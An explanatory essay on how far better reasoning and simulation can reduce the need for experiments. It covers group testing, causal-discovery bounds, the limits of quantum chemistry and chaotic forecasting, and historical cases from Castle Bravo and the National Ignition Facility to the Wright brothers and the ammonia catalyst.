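When new experiments are necessary, good planning can greatly reduce their number. Suppose one item in a batch of 1,000 is faulty, and a test can reveal whether a group of items includes it. Testing items one at a time takes up to 999 tests. A better plan is to number the items from 0 to 999 in binary, using ten digits each, and test ten pools. The first pool contains every item whose first digit is 1, the second every item whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each positive pool and 0 for each negative one, in order, gives the faulty item's number in binary.

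The planner can choose all ten pools in advance, so the tests can run at the same time. Nine tests cannot guarantee success, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns, too few to tell 1,000 items apart. More intelligence can therefore reduce the number of tests from 999 to ten, but no further unless the planner finds a test with more than two outcomes or already knows something about which items are likely to be faulty.

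*Group Testing* (2019) surveys the field of such methods. They work best when faults are rare. If half the items are faulty, nearly every large pool tests positive, so the result provides almost no information. According to *Individual testing is optimal for nonadaptive group testing in the linear regime* (2018), when a fixed share of the items is faulty and the tester must choose every test in advance, no method does better than testing each item separately.

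The general rule for choosing an experiment goes back to 1956, when, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts, the statistician Dennis Lindley described how to compare experiments by the information they are expected to provide. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines expected information gain as the average drop in uncertainty about the question. The planner works out how much each possible result would reduce the uncertainty, then averages these reductions, weighting each by the probability of the result.

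A reliable yes-or-no test with probability p of a yes gives an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. If exactly one of 1,000 equally likely items is positive, testing a single item gives about 0.011 bits, because the result is almost certainly no. Testing a pool of 500 gives a full bit, nearly 90 times as much.

This rule is harder to apply in science, because the planner needs a list of hypotheses and what each one predicts for every possible experiment. If the true hypothesis is not on the list, the planner may choose experiments that efficiently distinguish between wrong hypotheses. The basic rule also ignores time, so a planner with limited time would have to weigh the expected gain against how long each experiment takes.

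Working out what causes what is harder than finding a faulty item, but good design can similarly reduce the number of experiments needed. A traditional method varies one thing while holding everything else constant. In *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) calculate that this could take 295,245 experiments for ten genes that can each be at a high, medium or low level, but prove that nine are enough. For any N greater than two, N − 1 experiments that each randomise a single variable are sufficient, and in the worst case fewer experiments of this kind would not be. Anything that changes with the randomised variable must be one of its effects, and the correlations among the other variables still show which of them are directly linked.

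Randomising many variables at once reduces the number of experiments further. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show that the minimum that always suffices is log₂ N, rounded down, plus 1. That makes four experiments for ten genes, and ten for 1,000. Researchers can plan these experiments with the binary numbers from the pooled tests too. In the first experiment they randomise every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so for every pair of variables at least one experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone. These experiments don't depend on each other's results either, so a big enough laboratory could run all ten at once.

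The proofs assume that there are no hidden common causes and no feedback loops, that the sample is not a biased selection, and that the data are perfect. These conditions are hard to meet, especially in biology, where feedback is everywhere. Hidden common causes are also one of the main reasons for running randomised trials. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines guessed that N experiments on single variables would still be enough if there were hidden common causes. Eberhardt later disproved this with two different three-variable systems that give identical results in every single-variable experiment and can be told apart only by randomising two variables together. In the worst case, a system of 1,000 variables would need at least one experiment that controls 999 of them. Single-variable experiments are enough again if all the effects are linear, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption.

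The counts also treat a whole trial as one experiment, however many people take part. Suppose clofibrate really lowered the five-year death rate from 20.9 to 20.0 per cent. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 31,000 men in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. A cleverer analyst could reduce that number by predicting which men were likely to die anyway, but much of the variation in who dies within five years probably can't be predicted from anything doctors measure at the start.

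When each experiment can randomise only one variable, a planner who waits for each result can often skip experiments that it has made unnecessary, but running the rest one after another takes longer. *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (2023) gives a method that groups experiments into a limited number of rounds, running those in each round at the same time, and guarantees a limit on how far their total number can exceed a known minimum. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit for 1,000 variables is 1,000 times the minimum with one round, about 63 times with two, 30 times with three and 20 times with five. Further rounds hardly lower it. So if each experiment took a year, a planner could get most of the benefit of waiting for results in about five years.

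### Yudkowsky and Soares on trading thought for tests

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare research by very fast thinkers to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but the shopping would still take an hour however fast the car was. They list six ways thinking could reduce the need for tests or the time spent waiting for them.

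The best-supported way to reduce the number of experiments is to run many tests at once and separate the results afterwards, as pooled tests and simultaneous randomisation do. This can cut a thousand experiments to ten. It is easier with cells in a dish than with patients, who might be harmed by taking ten experimental drugs at once.

Another approach is to replace a slow, reliable test with many fast, unreliable ones in parallel. If each test is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result of 21 tests is right about 97 per cent of the time. But if the tests all share a flaw, such as using mouse cells that respond differently from human ones, repeating them only makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

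Another suggestion is to think harder until one finds a faster test that is about as reliable, such as a one-month blood marker for lung fibrosis. This assumes that a drug that improves the early measure will also improve the final outcome. That assumption can fail badly, as it did when drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

Old data can make a new test unnecessary if they already distinguish between the hypotheses. For causal questions, the data must include relevant interventions or be combined with assumptions that can stand in for them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. This example fits the exception for known mechanisms, because programmers build the laws of motion into the simulator, and people learned those laws partly from experiments.

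Better instruments save time by making each measurement faster, not by reducing how many are necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bacterium that responds to radio signals and carries out an AI's instructions much faster than laboratory staff could. Someone would first have to develop the bacterium, presumably with ordinary slow experiments.

Their historical example is the Human Genome Project. By their account, it was expected to take 15 years and $3 billion but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the final two years using improved methods and equipment. It is a good example of people removing a bottleneck, though the total time fell by only about 13 per cent. The saving might have been far larger if the improved methods had existed at the start, but developing them was part of the work. Researchers also still measured the sequence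 rather than deducing it. About 8 per cent of the genome, mostly highly repetitive stretches, remained unread until 2022, when better sequencing machines made it possible to finish.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to space probes. Software engineers can try things and fix what breaks, but a failed probe is very expensive, so its designers put much more effort into getting it right beforehand. People do think more when experiments cost more. But probe designers can also rely on well-established physics, and they shake, heat and freeze the hardware on the ground before launch. Much of the experimenting still happens, just earlier. And people usually send a probe to collect data that nobody could work out from Earth.

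The remaining suggestion is to take the ten best guesses about how the world works and build something that will function whichever is true. This can remove the need for a test if one of the ten is right and a single device can work under all of them. It suits engineering better than medicine, where a patient can't safely take ten drugs in case one of them works. An engineering example is the GPS test satellite launched in 1977, which had a relativity correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. (Yudkowsky and Soares say incorrectly that GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.) The design would have worked whether or not Einstein was right, but the engineers still ran an experiment. They left the correction off for about three weeks, measured how fast the clock ran in orbit, found that it agreed closely with Einstein's prediction,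 and then switched the correction on.

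## What simulation can and cannot replace

The GPS engineers could calculate how fast a clock would run in orbit because they had Einstein's equations. Physicists also have equations for nearly everything else that people deal with on Earth, which is the best argument for replacing experiments with simulation. In a 1929 passage that the University of Rochester reproduces, Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that physicists already knew the laws behind all of chemistry. He said the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to equations too complicated to solve.

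*The Theory of Everything*, a 2000 paper by the physicists Laughlin and Pines, gives the basic equation for air, water, rocks, fire and people in two lines. Its only inputs are Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, and the masses and charges of electrons and atomic nuclei. The equation leaves out gravity and nuclear reactions, which hardly matter for chemistry or biology.

*The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) argues that future discoveries in physics are unlikely to change the rules for everyday matter. If an unknown particle noticeably affected ordinary atoms, physicists could create it by smashing ordinary particles together, and they would have seen it by now. Any particle still undiscovered must be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to noticeably affect a living cell.

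On this view, experiments were necessary to find the laws, and since then they have only saved computing time. A lung is an arrangement of particles that obey a known equation, so a big enough computer could calculate a drug's effect on it. Carroll doesn't go that far, and says that understanding particles is little help with psychology or economics. The four obstacles in practice are the amount of computation required, chaos, missing inputs and the need to check the answer.

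### The cost of an exact calculation

Fifty coins on a table are each either heads or tails, so 50 bits can record how they landed. Quantum particles are harder to describe, because a group of them can be in a combination of all its possible arrangements at once. An exact description needs a number for every arrangement, and each added two-state particle doubles the number of arrangements. Fifty of these particles have 2⁵⁰ arrangements, or about a million billion. Storing one 16-byte number for each takes about 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes).

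In *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 qubits on the JUPITER supercomputer. They had only an eighth of the memory they needed, so they stored each number in two bytes, which generally loses some precision. Simulating 60 qubits would take about a thousand times as much memory as 50. A description of 270 qubits would contain more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

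Laughlin and Pines conclude that no computer will ever solve the Schrödinger equation accurately for more than about ten particles. Chemists can calculate larger systems approximately, but Laughlin and Pines call the approximations "art keyed to experiment". They warn that the approximations are least reliable where experiments are scarce, which is where a substitute for experiments would be most useful.

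The most widely used approximation is density functional theory, which replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density, a single number for each point in space. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the formula for one term, which covers some of the subtler ways electrons affect each other. The computation for the simpler versions grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a molecule takes about eight times as much computation, whereas storing the joint state would require squaring the amount of memory. However, the answer is no longer guaranteed to be right, because chemists have to choose among hundreds of approximations for the unknown term. They often do so by looking at which ones have matched experiments on similar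 molecules.

To predict laboratory results reliably, a calculation typically needs an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five. Luise and colleagues trained a neural network called Skala to approximate the unknown term in density functional theory. Its weighted average error on a standard set of test problems was 2.8 kcal/mol, lower than that of leading approximations that require more computation. An error of 2.8 kcal/mol in a barrier would still change the predicted speed by a factor of more than 100.

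Skala was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from slower, more exact calculations rather than laboratory measurements. Computation can therefore produce training data for models like Skala, as long as the slower calculations are reliable. Chemists know these calculations are reliable because they have compared the results with experiments on small molecules.

Most of the exact calculation may also be avoidable, because real molecules can be much simpler than the worst case. The FeMo-cofactor is a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms that helps some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form that living things can use. Many researchers thought its electrons were too complicated for ordinary computers, and it became a standard target for quantum computers. The usual model has the equivalent of 152 two-state particles, and an exact description would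 take about 10⁴⁷ bytes.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the model's lowest energy to within about 1 kcal/mol on ordinary computers, whereas an earlier attempt had been off by around 63 kcal/mol. They realised that the electrons have a great many competing arrangements but that each one is fairly simple. So they started from 78,750 guesses, discarded nearly all of them using quick calculations, and put most of their effort into the few that remained. The most computationally demanding part took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. This result supports people who expect a lot from intelligence, because it depended on a good idea about the structure of the problem, which no amount of memory could have replaced.

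The calculation by Zhai and colleagues did not replace an experiment. Nobody can measure the total energy they calculated, and they used it mainly to test computing methods. They took the positions of the atoms from X-ray measurements of crystals. Several arrangements of the electrons were too close in energy to tell apart, and a laboratory study with labelled iron atoms ruled out one family of them. To explain how the cofactor converts nitrogen, chemists would also need the energies of every intermediate step, in a protein whose atoms keep moving.

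Quantum computers would avoid the memory problem, because a qubit is itself a two-state quantum particle. Laughlin and Pines were therefore wrong to rule out every future computer. According to *Utility-scale quantum computational chemistry* (2026), a quantum computer with enough resources could guarantee any accuracy the user chose, within a given set of electron orbitals. But *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the FeMo-cofactor model would take nearly 16 million physical qubits and 1.4 days. It also finds that even if a suitable quantum computer cost only $7,000 an hour, ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of the seven difficult systems it compares. For the seventh, the FeMo-cofactor, which computer is cheaper depends on the classical method one assumes.

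### Chaos

A simulation can be exact and take little compute but still go wrong because of a tiny error in its starting point. In a chaotic system, small errors keep doubling until the forecast is no better than a guess. If the doubling time is T, the starting error is E₀ and the largest possible error is E, the forecast lasts for T × log₂(E/E₀).

Large improvements in measurement precision extend a forecast relatively little, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Errors in Amodei's example grew tenfold a day. If they double every two days instead, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days, because the error needs about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024) to reach the same size. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends the forecast by about 40 days.

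The atmosphere is probably worse than this, because smaller errors grow faster. Errors in the position of a thunderstorm grow within minutes or hours, while errors in a weather system thousands of kilometres wide take days. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, fitted a formula for this growth to results from a US weather model. By their formula, a forecast that starts with an error a tenth of the maximum lasts about 12 days. Reducing that error a thousandfold adds less than four days, and the limit is about 16 days however small the error. They read their data off a published graph for a single model, so the exact number is uncertain, but several other studies also put the limit at around two weeks.

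Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute that limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to search in hindsight for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for 2020. Small changes to the recorded starting conditions cut the average ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent. When they fitted the starting conditions to the following 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days.

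A forecaster couldn't have done this, because the search used the weather that came afterwards. Starting conditions fitted to only 14 days of weather still gave better forecasts than usual until about day 30, so the search wasn't just memorising the answer. But anyone who has those 14 days of weather can start a new forecast from day 14. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions to another AI model, the error fell by 21 per cent at best, so much of the original improvement probably came from cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI weather models also lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors. This makes them a doubtful guide to the limit that such growth places on forecasting.

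Chaos is less of an obstacle when people only need an average. Nobody can predict where each eddy behind a wing will be, but engineers want to know the lift, which barely depends on the eddies' exact positions. Climate scientists can estimate how much warmer summers will be in 2050 without forecasting the weather on any particular day. When the exact course of events matters, new measurements can correct a simulation's errors, so weather forecasters add them to their models several times a day.

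### Inputs that somebody has to measure

The laws of physics describe how a system changes, but they don't specify what is in it. Someone who knew every law and nothing else could not deduce that dogs exist, or which proteins a lung cell makes. To simulate a cell, a programmer needs to know which molecules it contains, how many of each, and how fast they react.

In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published a simulation of a whole cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*. They chose it because it has only 525 genes, among the fewest known in any organism that can be grown in a laboratory. Even this simulation needed more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications, and where nobody had measured a quantity in this bacterium, they used values from other bacteria. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as a real cell takes to divide.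 Faster computers would shorten the simulation, but not the decades of laboratory work that produced its data.

In principle, a chemist could calculate the reaction rates from quantum mechanics instead of measuring them. But an error of a few kilocalories per mole in the calculated energy barrier can make the rate wrong by a factor of 100. A cell also has thousands of reactions, and most of them involve large molecules that are harder to model than the ones in Skala's tests.

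A simulation can also help researchers fill in its gaps. The same research group later compared the simulated and real growth of bacteria that lacked one gene. Where the two differed, the group worked out which enzyme rates would remove the difference, then measured some of those rates and confirmed the predictions. This can save experiments, because measuring growth is usually easier than isolating an enzyme, but it still replaces one measurement with another. AI models of cells are designed to work without most of the individual rates by learning from data on how whole cells respond, but those data also come from laboratories.

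### Checking the answer

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can verify a computer model of a natural system, meaning prove that it is true. Such a proof is possible only in a closed system, where the model contains everything that matters, and natural systems are open. A groundwater modeller, for example, has to guess what the rock is like between boreholes, and rain, earthquakes or new wells can change the conditions later. Even if the model's predictions come true, two of its errors may have cancelled out, or a different model might have made the same predictions. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions can confirm a model to some degree, but they think models are most useful for exploring what might happen and for showing where more data are needed.

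A reasonable reply is that the argument applies to all of science. Nobody can prove a law of physics true either, and a mouse experiment is also an imperfect model of an open system, the human patient. Engineers use the word "validation" for a more modest test. They compare the simulation with measurements that nobody used to build it, see how large the errors are, and judge whether the next case is similar enough to the ones they checked. Oreskes and colleagues would call this confirmation, so the disagreement is partly about words.

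The reply works well for weather forecasts, which forecasters can check every day. It works much less well for a nuclear waste store, one of the cases that worried Oreskes and colleagues. A model of the store has to be right about the next 10,000 years, and nobody can measure how the store will behave over that time.

A computer can also catch some errors without any measurement, when a program has solved its equations badly. Koh and colleagues found such errors in published energies for models of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs in the body. The worst was about 20 kcal/mol too high. The method used to calculate it can produce a wrong answer and still pass strict tests of whether the calculation has finished. Two independent calculations exposed the mistake. But if the equations leave out a real effect, a second program that uses the same equations will leave it out too,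 and their results will agree.

Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility together guarantee that no purely computational system can discover all truths about nature. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Irreducibility means that the quickest way to find out what some systems will do is to go through every step. Neither result shows that any particular question in chemistry or medicine needs an experiment, and a simulation does go through every step. Duraisamy's claim that simulations have their own biases and need regular checks against data has much better support.

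### Wings, warheads and fusion

Aircraft wing design is probably the best example of simulation replacing tests. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981. For the 787, which first flew in 2009, it tested 11, after more than 800,000 processor hours on supercomputers. The equations for air flow have been known since the 19th century, but solving them down to the smallest eddy around a whole aircraft still takes far too much computing. Engineers instead approximate the small eddies with formulas tuned to experiments. These formulas work well for smooth flow at cruising speed and less well near a stall, when the air separates from the wing.

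Simulation was less successful with the 787's structure. In a ground test in 2009, Boeing bent the wings of a complete aircraft and found damage where they join the body, because the strain was higher than its computer model had predicted. Boeing reinforced the joint, and the first flight was nearly six months late. Duraisamy points out in another essay, *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, that a new airliner still needs prototypes and thousands of hours of physical tests. He guesses that AI could speed up about 30 per cent of the work. Even if that part took no time, the whole project would go only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7).

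Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, then stopped testing altogether, and has since relied on simulation to judge whether its ageing warheads would still work. Programmers check their codes against the records of the old tests. The weapons laboratories also take sample warheads apart every year, X-ray imitation bomb cores as explosives crush them, and set off small underground experiments with plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction.

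To find out how plutonium changes over decades, researchers mixed in a more radioactive form of it, which made the metal age about 16 times faster. An experiment can sometimes be shortened in this way even when its duration seems fixed. The method depends on knowing that radioactive decay causes most of the ageing, so increasing the decay rate speeds up the ageing.

Every year since the 1990s, the heads of the laboratories have reported that the stockpile doesn't need a nuclear test. This may well be a success for simulation, as it is usually called, but nobody has exploded a warhead to check. The programme's task is also fairly easy in one respect, because the warhead designs worked in earlier tests and it only has to determine whether small changes have spoiled the warheads.

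An earlier bomb shows the danger of leaving something out of a calculation. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but it released 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died months later.

About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium fuses readily. The designers treated the other 60 per cent, lithium-7, as practically inert. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron. The extra tritium fed the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium.

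A more careful physicist could have seen that the reaction was possible. The masses of the nuclei, already known at the time, imply that it needs a neutron with an energy of at least 2.8 million electronvolts, and fusion of deuterium and tritium produces neutrons with 14 million. But someone had to measure how often the reaction would happen, because physicists could not calculate this from the theory of the time. That would have taken a laboratory experiment with a beam of neutrons and a sample of lithium-7, which is vastly cheaper than a bomb. Repeating the original calculation, or running it on a faster computer, would not have helped.

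The National Ignition Facility in California had the opposite problem. Its experiments released far less energy than the codes predicted. The facility focuses 192 laser beams on a small container that holds a capsule of fusion fuel, producing X-rays that crush the capsule. The aim was ignition, which the facility defines as getting more energy from fusion than the lasers deliver. When experiments began in earnest around 2010, simulations of the chosen design predicted more than ten megajoules of fusion energy from a laser pulse of under two megajoules. The managers planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. By then the best shots had released only about 0.002 or 0.003 megajoules, several thousand times less than the simulations predicted.

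The designers had tested their codes on earlier lasers, but the new one was dozens of times as energetic. The real capsules did not collapse evenly enough, and material from the shell mixed with the fuel and cooled it. This was partly because the extremely thin membrane holding the capsule in place disturbed the collapse much more than the designers had expected. The laser did not achieve ignition until 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

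Simulations helped achieve ignition because researchers corrected them after each round of shots. Before the successful shot, a team at the laboratory combined simulations with the results of earlier experiments and estimated a more than 70 per cent chance of ignition. The codes' predictions had become much more accurate after a decade of measurements on the machine. A more intelligent team might have needed fewer shots, for instance by suspecting the membrane sooner. It is harder to believe that anyone could have listed every such flaw in advance and known which ones mattered.

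### Forecasts that learn from old weather

Conventional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI models leave out most of this physics and instead learn how the weather tends to change from one day or hour to the next. They learn this from a reconstruction of about 40 years of global weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models now beat the best conventional ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

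They also do well with hurricanes. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was trained on the same kind of reconstruction and on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. In September 2026, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the model had so far predicted that season's storm paths better than the official US forecasts, by up to 30 per cent five days ahead, and had about matched them on storm strength.

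This success partly supports the optimists about data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an older estimate that skilful forecasting from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search for a past day whose weather almost exactly matched today's. A neural network can learn general patterns instead, and 40 years of records were enough. Estimates of how much data a question needs depend on the method used, and a better method may need far less.

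But AI replaced the conventional simulation, not the measurements. Duraisamy, crediting his colleague Karen Willcox, notes that the AI models depend on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on ways of combining them with sensor data. Each new forecast also starts from current observations from satellites, balloons, ships and weather stations.

The training data for the AI models leave out small, fast motions such as individual gusts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models are so accurate because they learn the usual effect of these motions on large weather systems without reproducing the errors that grow from them. They tested this on four versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather, each with a different time step. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time, and so has to follow faster changes, gave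 them for only 2.0 days. So a computer forecasts the weather better by leaving out detail than by calculating more of it, which is nearly the opposite of the hope that one could predict everything by following every particle.

AI weather models can be wrong about physics in ways that don't show up in everyday forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one to run backwards, and it could work out from today's weather what the weather had been up to 6.5 days earlier. With the real equations this should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase the details of the past and small errors grow rapidly when the calculation runs in reverse. More seriously for users, AI models have trouble forecasting extremes of a kind that never occurred in their training data, such as unprecedented storms, which are the ones people most need to be warned about.

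### When simulation has been enough

Simulation has mostly replaced tests where people had already tested many similar things. A new wing at cruising speed behaves much like earlier wings, and the weather on most days resembles weather from the past 40 years. The two failures were less like anything recorded before. Castle Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel, and the laser in California crushed a capsule harder than any earlier laser had.

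Measurements of a device's parts can make up for the lack of a long test record, or even of a single full test, when the parts combine in a simple way. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 was the first of its kind to explode, and its designers had not thought a full test worthwhile. Its mechanism was a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another. Physicists had already measured how uranium reacts to neutrons, and in small experiments they had set off chain reactions that lasted a fraction of a second and caused no explosion. They did test the more complicated plutonium bomb, in New Mexico, three weeks before Hiroshima.

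A simulation's result also has to be accurate enough for its use. The designers of the Hiroshima bomb needed to know that it would explode, but could tolerate a large error in their estimate of its power. A chemist comparing how tightly two similar molecules bind to a protein may need an error below 1 kcal/mol, which a calculation often can't guarantee.

Simulation is much easier to rely on when a later test will catch its mistakes. Boeing's simulations only had to pick out the 11 wings worth building, and the wind tunnel would have shown if one of them was bad. Many other uses of simulation also reduce the number of experiments, sometimes by a large factor, but keep the last and slowest one. Luise and colleagues say that chemists who screen molecules by computer often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large share fail, so more accurate calculations would save a lot of laboratory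 work.

A drug for lung fibrosis meets few of these conditions. Nobody has usable equations for how a lung scars or has measured most of the reaction rates in its cells. No approved drug has reversed the scarring, so researchers have no successful treatment to check a simulation against. Chemists can still use simulation to screen out unpromising molecules before laboratory work, but only the 52-week trial would show whether a drug helps patients.

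## Discoveries led by experiment

History is another kind of evidence, because it shows what people had failed to work out before they ran an experiment. For each of the four cases below, the questions are whether existing data already contained the information, and whether a much better reasoner, knowing only what people knew at the time, could have managed with fewer trials.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

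In 1901, a glider designer could calculate lift by multiplying four numbers: the wing's area, the square of the wind speed, a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle, and a constant for air pressure. Wilbur and Orville Wright took their coefficients from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. The constant, 0.005, went back to the 18th-century engineer John Smeaton. It was supposed to be the pressure, in pounds per square foot, on a flat plate facing a wind of one mile an hour.

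NASA says that the Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, at an angle of 5 degrees in a 15-mile-an-hour wind. In practice, it could barely lift its own 100 pounds, even at a much steeper angle. The brothers measured only a third of the lift they had calculated.

Part of the explanation was already in print. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), a letter of 26 September to an engineer who advised the brothers, Wilbur mentioned that Samuel Langley and the US Weather Bureau had measured Smeaton's constant at about 0.0032. The modern value is 0.00326. Chanute replied in *Chicago, October 12, 1901* that published values ranged from 0.0033 to 0.00492, and that the high ones seemed to come from measurements in natural wind. A careful reader could have corrected the constant without a new test. But that correction lowers the predicted lift only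 to two-thirds of the original figure, and half of the corrected prediction was still missing.

The Wright brothers suspected that Lilienthal's lift table was wrong. They mounted a curved surface and a flat plate two-thirds its size on a horizontal bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle, and rode it. Both surfaces met the same wind, so Smeaton's constant cancelled out. According to the table, the two should have balanced with the curved surface at 5 degrees. In *Dayton, October 6, 1901*, Wilbur reported that balancing them took 18 degrees, and said he was "absolutely certain" that the table was seriously wrong.

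He was mostly mistaken. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end and a balance inside. NASA says they made between 100 and 200 small model wings and studied about 30 in detail, changing one feature at a time. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says they tested 38 models, each at 45 angles, which would be about 1,700 readings. By mid-December they had found that Lilienthal's table was largely right for the long, narrow wing it described, but they had applied it to a shorter, broader wing with a different curve. Their 1902 glider had wings more than six times as long as they were wide, up from about three times, and overcame the problem with lift.

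No existing table covered all the wing shapes the Wright brothers wanted to compare in 1901, so they had to measure lift and drag themselves. A much better reasoner could perhaps have calculated the lift and then tested only a handful of wings, mainly to find their drag and the angle at which they stalled. The equations for air flow were already more than 50 years old. Martin Kutta worked out the lift of a curved plate on paper in 1902, and by 1918 Ludwig Prandtl had worked out, also on paper, how lift depends on a wing's proportions. By Prandtl's approximate formula, a wing six times as long as it is wide has about a quarter more lift per square foot than one three times as long as it is wide, at the same angle.

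That would have saved little time, though. Wilbur expected the new apparatus to give a wing's lift at every angle up to 30 degrees in half an hour, and the whole series took about three months.

### The ammonia catalyst

Most nitrogen fertiliser starts as ammonia, which factories make from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. The two gases react far too slowly without a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. In 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated the process in his laboratory with osmium and uranium as catalysts, but neither suited a factory. Carl Bosch led the chemical company BASF's work on the process. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), he explained that osmium turns into a vapour on contact with air and that oxygen and water ruin uranium. Osmium was also extremely scarce. Bosch put the world's supply at a few kilograms,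 while Gerhard Ertl, who won a Nobel Prize in 2007 partly for explaining this reaction, put it at 80 kilograms.

Alwin Mittasch, who ran BASF's catalyst research, looked for a substitute by testing one material after another. Chemists had no theory for ranking the candidates, because the quantum mechanics they now use to calculate how strongly nitrogen sticks to a metal did not yet exist. The best catalyst was iron with small amounts of other substances, such as aluminium and potassium compounds. Haber had tried pure iron hundreds of times without success.

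Sources disagree about how many tests this took. Bosch gives 20,000, including later work to improve the catalyst, while Ertl says only thousands. Other accounts give about 10,000 tests, or more than 20,000 different materials. The last figure is probably a count of tests, not materials, since a promising mixture needed many tests.

The main discovery came early, whatever the total number of tests. By January 1910 Mittasch could show that a mixed catalyst worked about as well as osmium. His laboratory could eventually test 50 to 100 materials a week. Even at 100 a week throughout 1909, it would have tested only about 5,000 by then, so if Bosch's total is right, most of the tests came afterwards.

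The winning mixture probably could not have been found in existing data, because hardly anyone had tried such mixtures at high pressure. A better reasoner could still have reduced the number of tests, though perhaps not to a handful. Pooling many additives in one sample, as in the tests described earlier, works badly here because some substances, such as sulphur, poison the catalyst and would hide the benefit of the rest.

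Mittasch's team also had an idea to guide its search. In a patent of April 1910, BASF suggested that the additives form a fine skeleton within the metal, which keeps its surface from deteriorating. Bosch said that the team had a broadly correct idea of this from the start and that it helped them considerably. The details took much longer to work out. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) describes research which found that some additives form cement-like minerals that stabilise the porous iron, while mobile potassium covers its surface.

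Other parts of the project were harder to speed up by thinking. BASF needed a catalyst that would last, so individual tests took a long time, and 24 small reactors ran day and night for years. When Bosch's team built larger reactors, the first two steel tubes burst after 80 hours. The team suspected nitrogen, because earlier researchers had reported that it could make iron brittle. Under the microscope, they found that hydrogen had entered the hot steel and removed its carbon.

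They tried other metals with little success, then changed the design. A thin lining of soft steel kept the gas in but let a little hydrogen seep through, and holes in the strong outer jacket let that hydrogen escape before it could do damage. This worked in the first reactor they built. The team learned of the problem from burst tubes, but a much better designer might have thought of the lining sooner.

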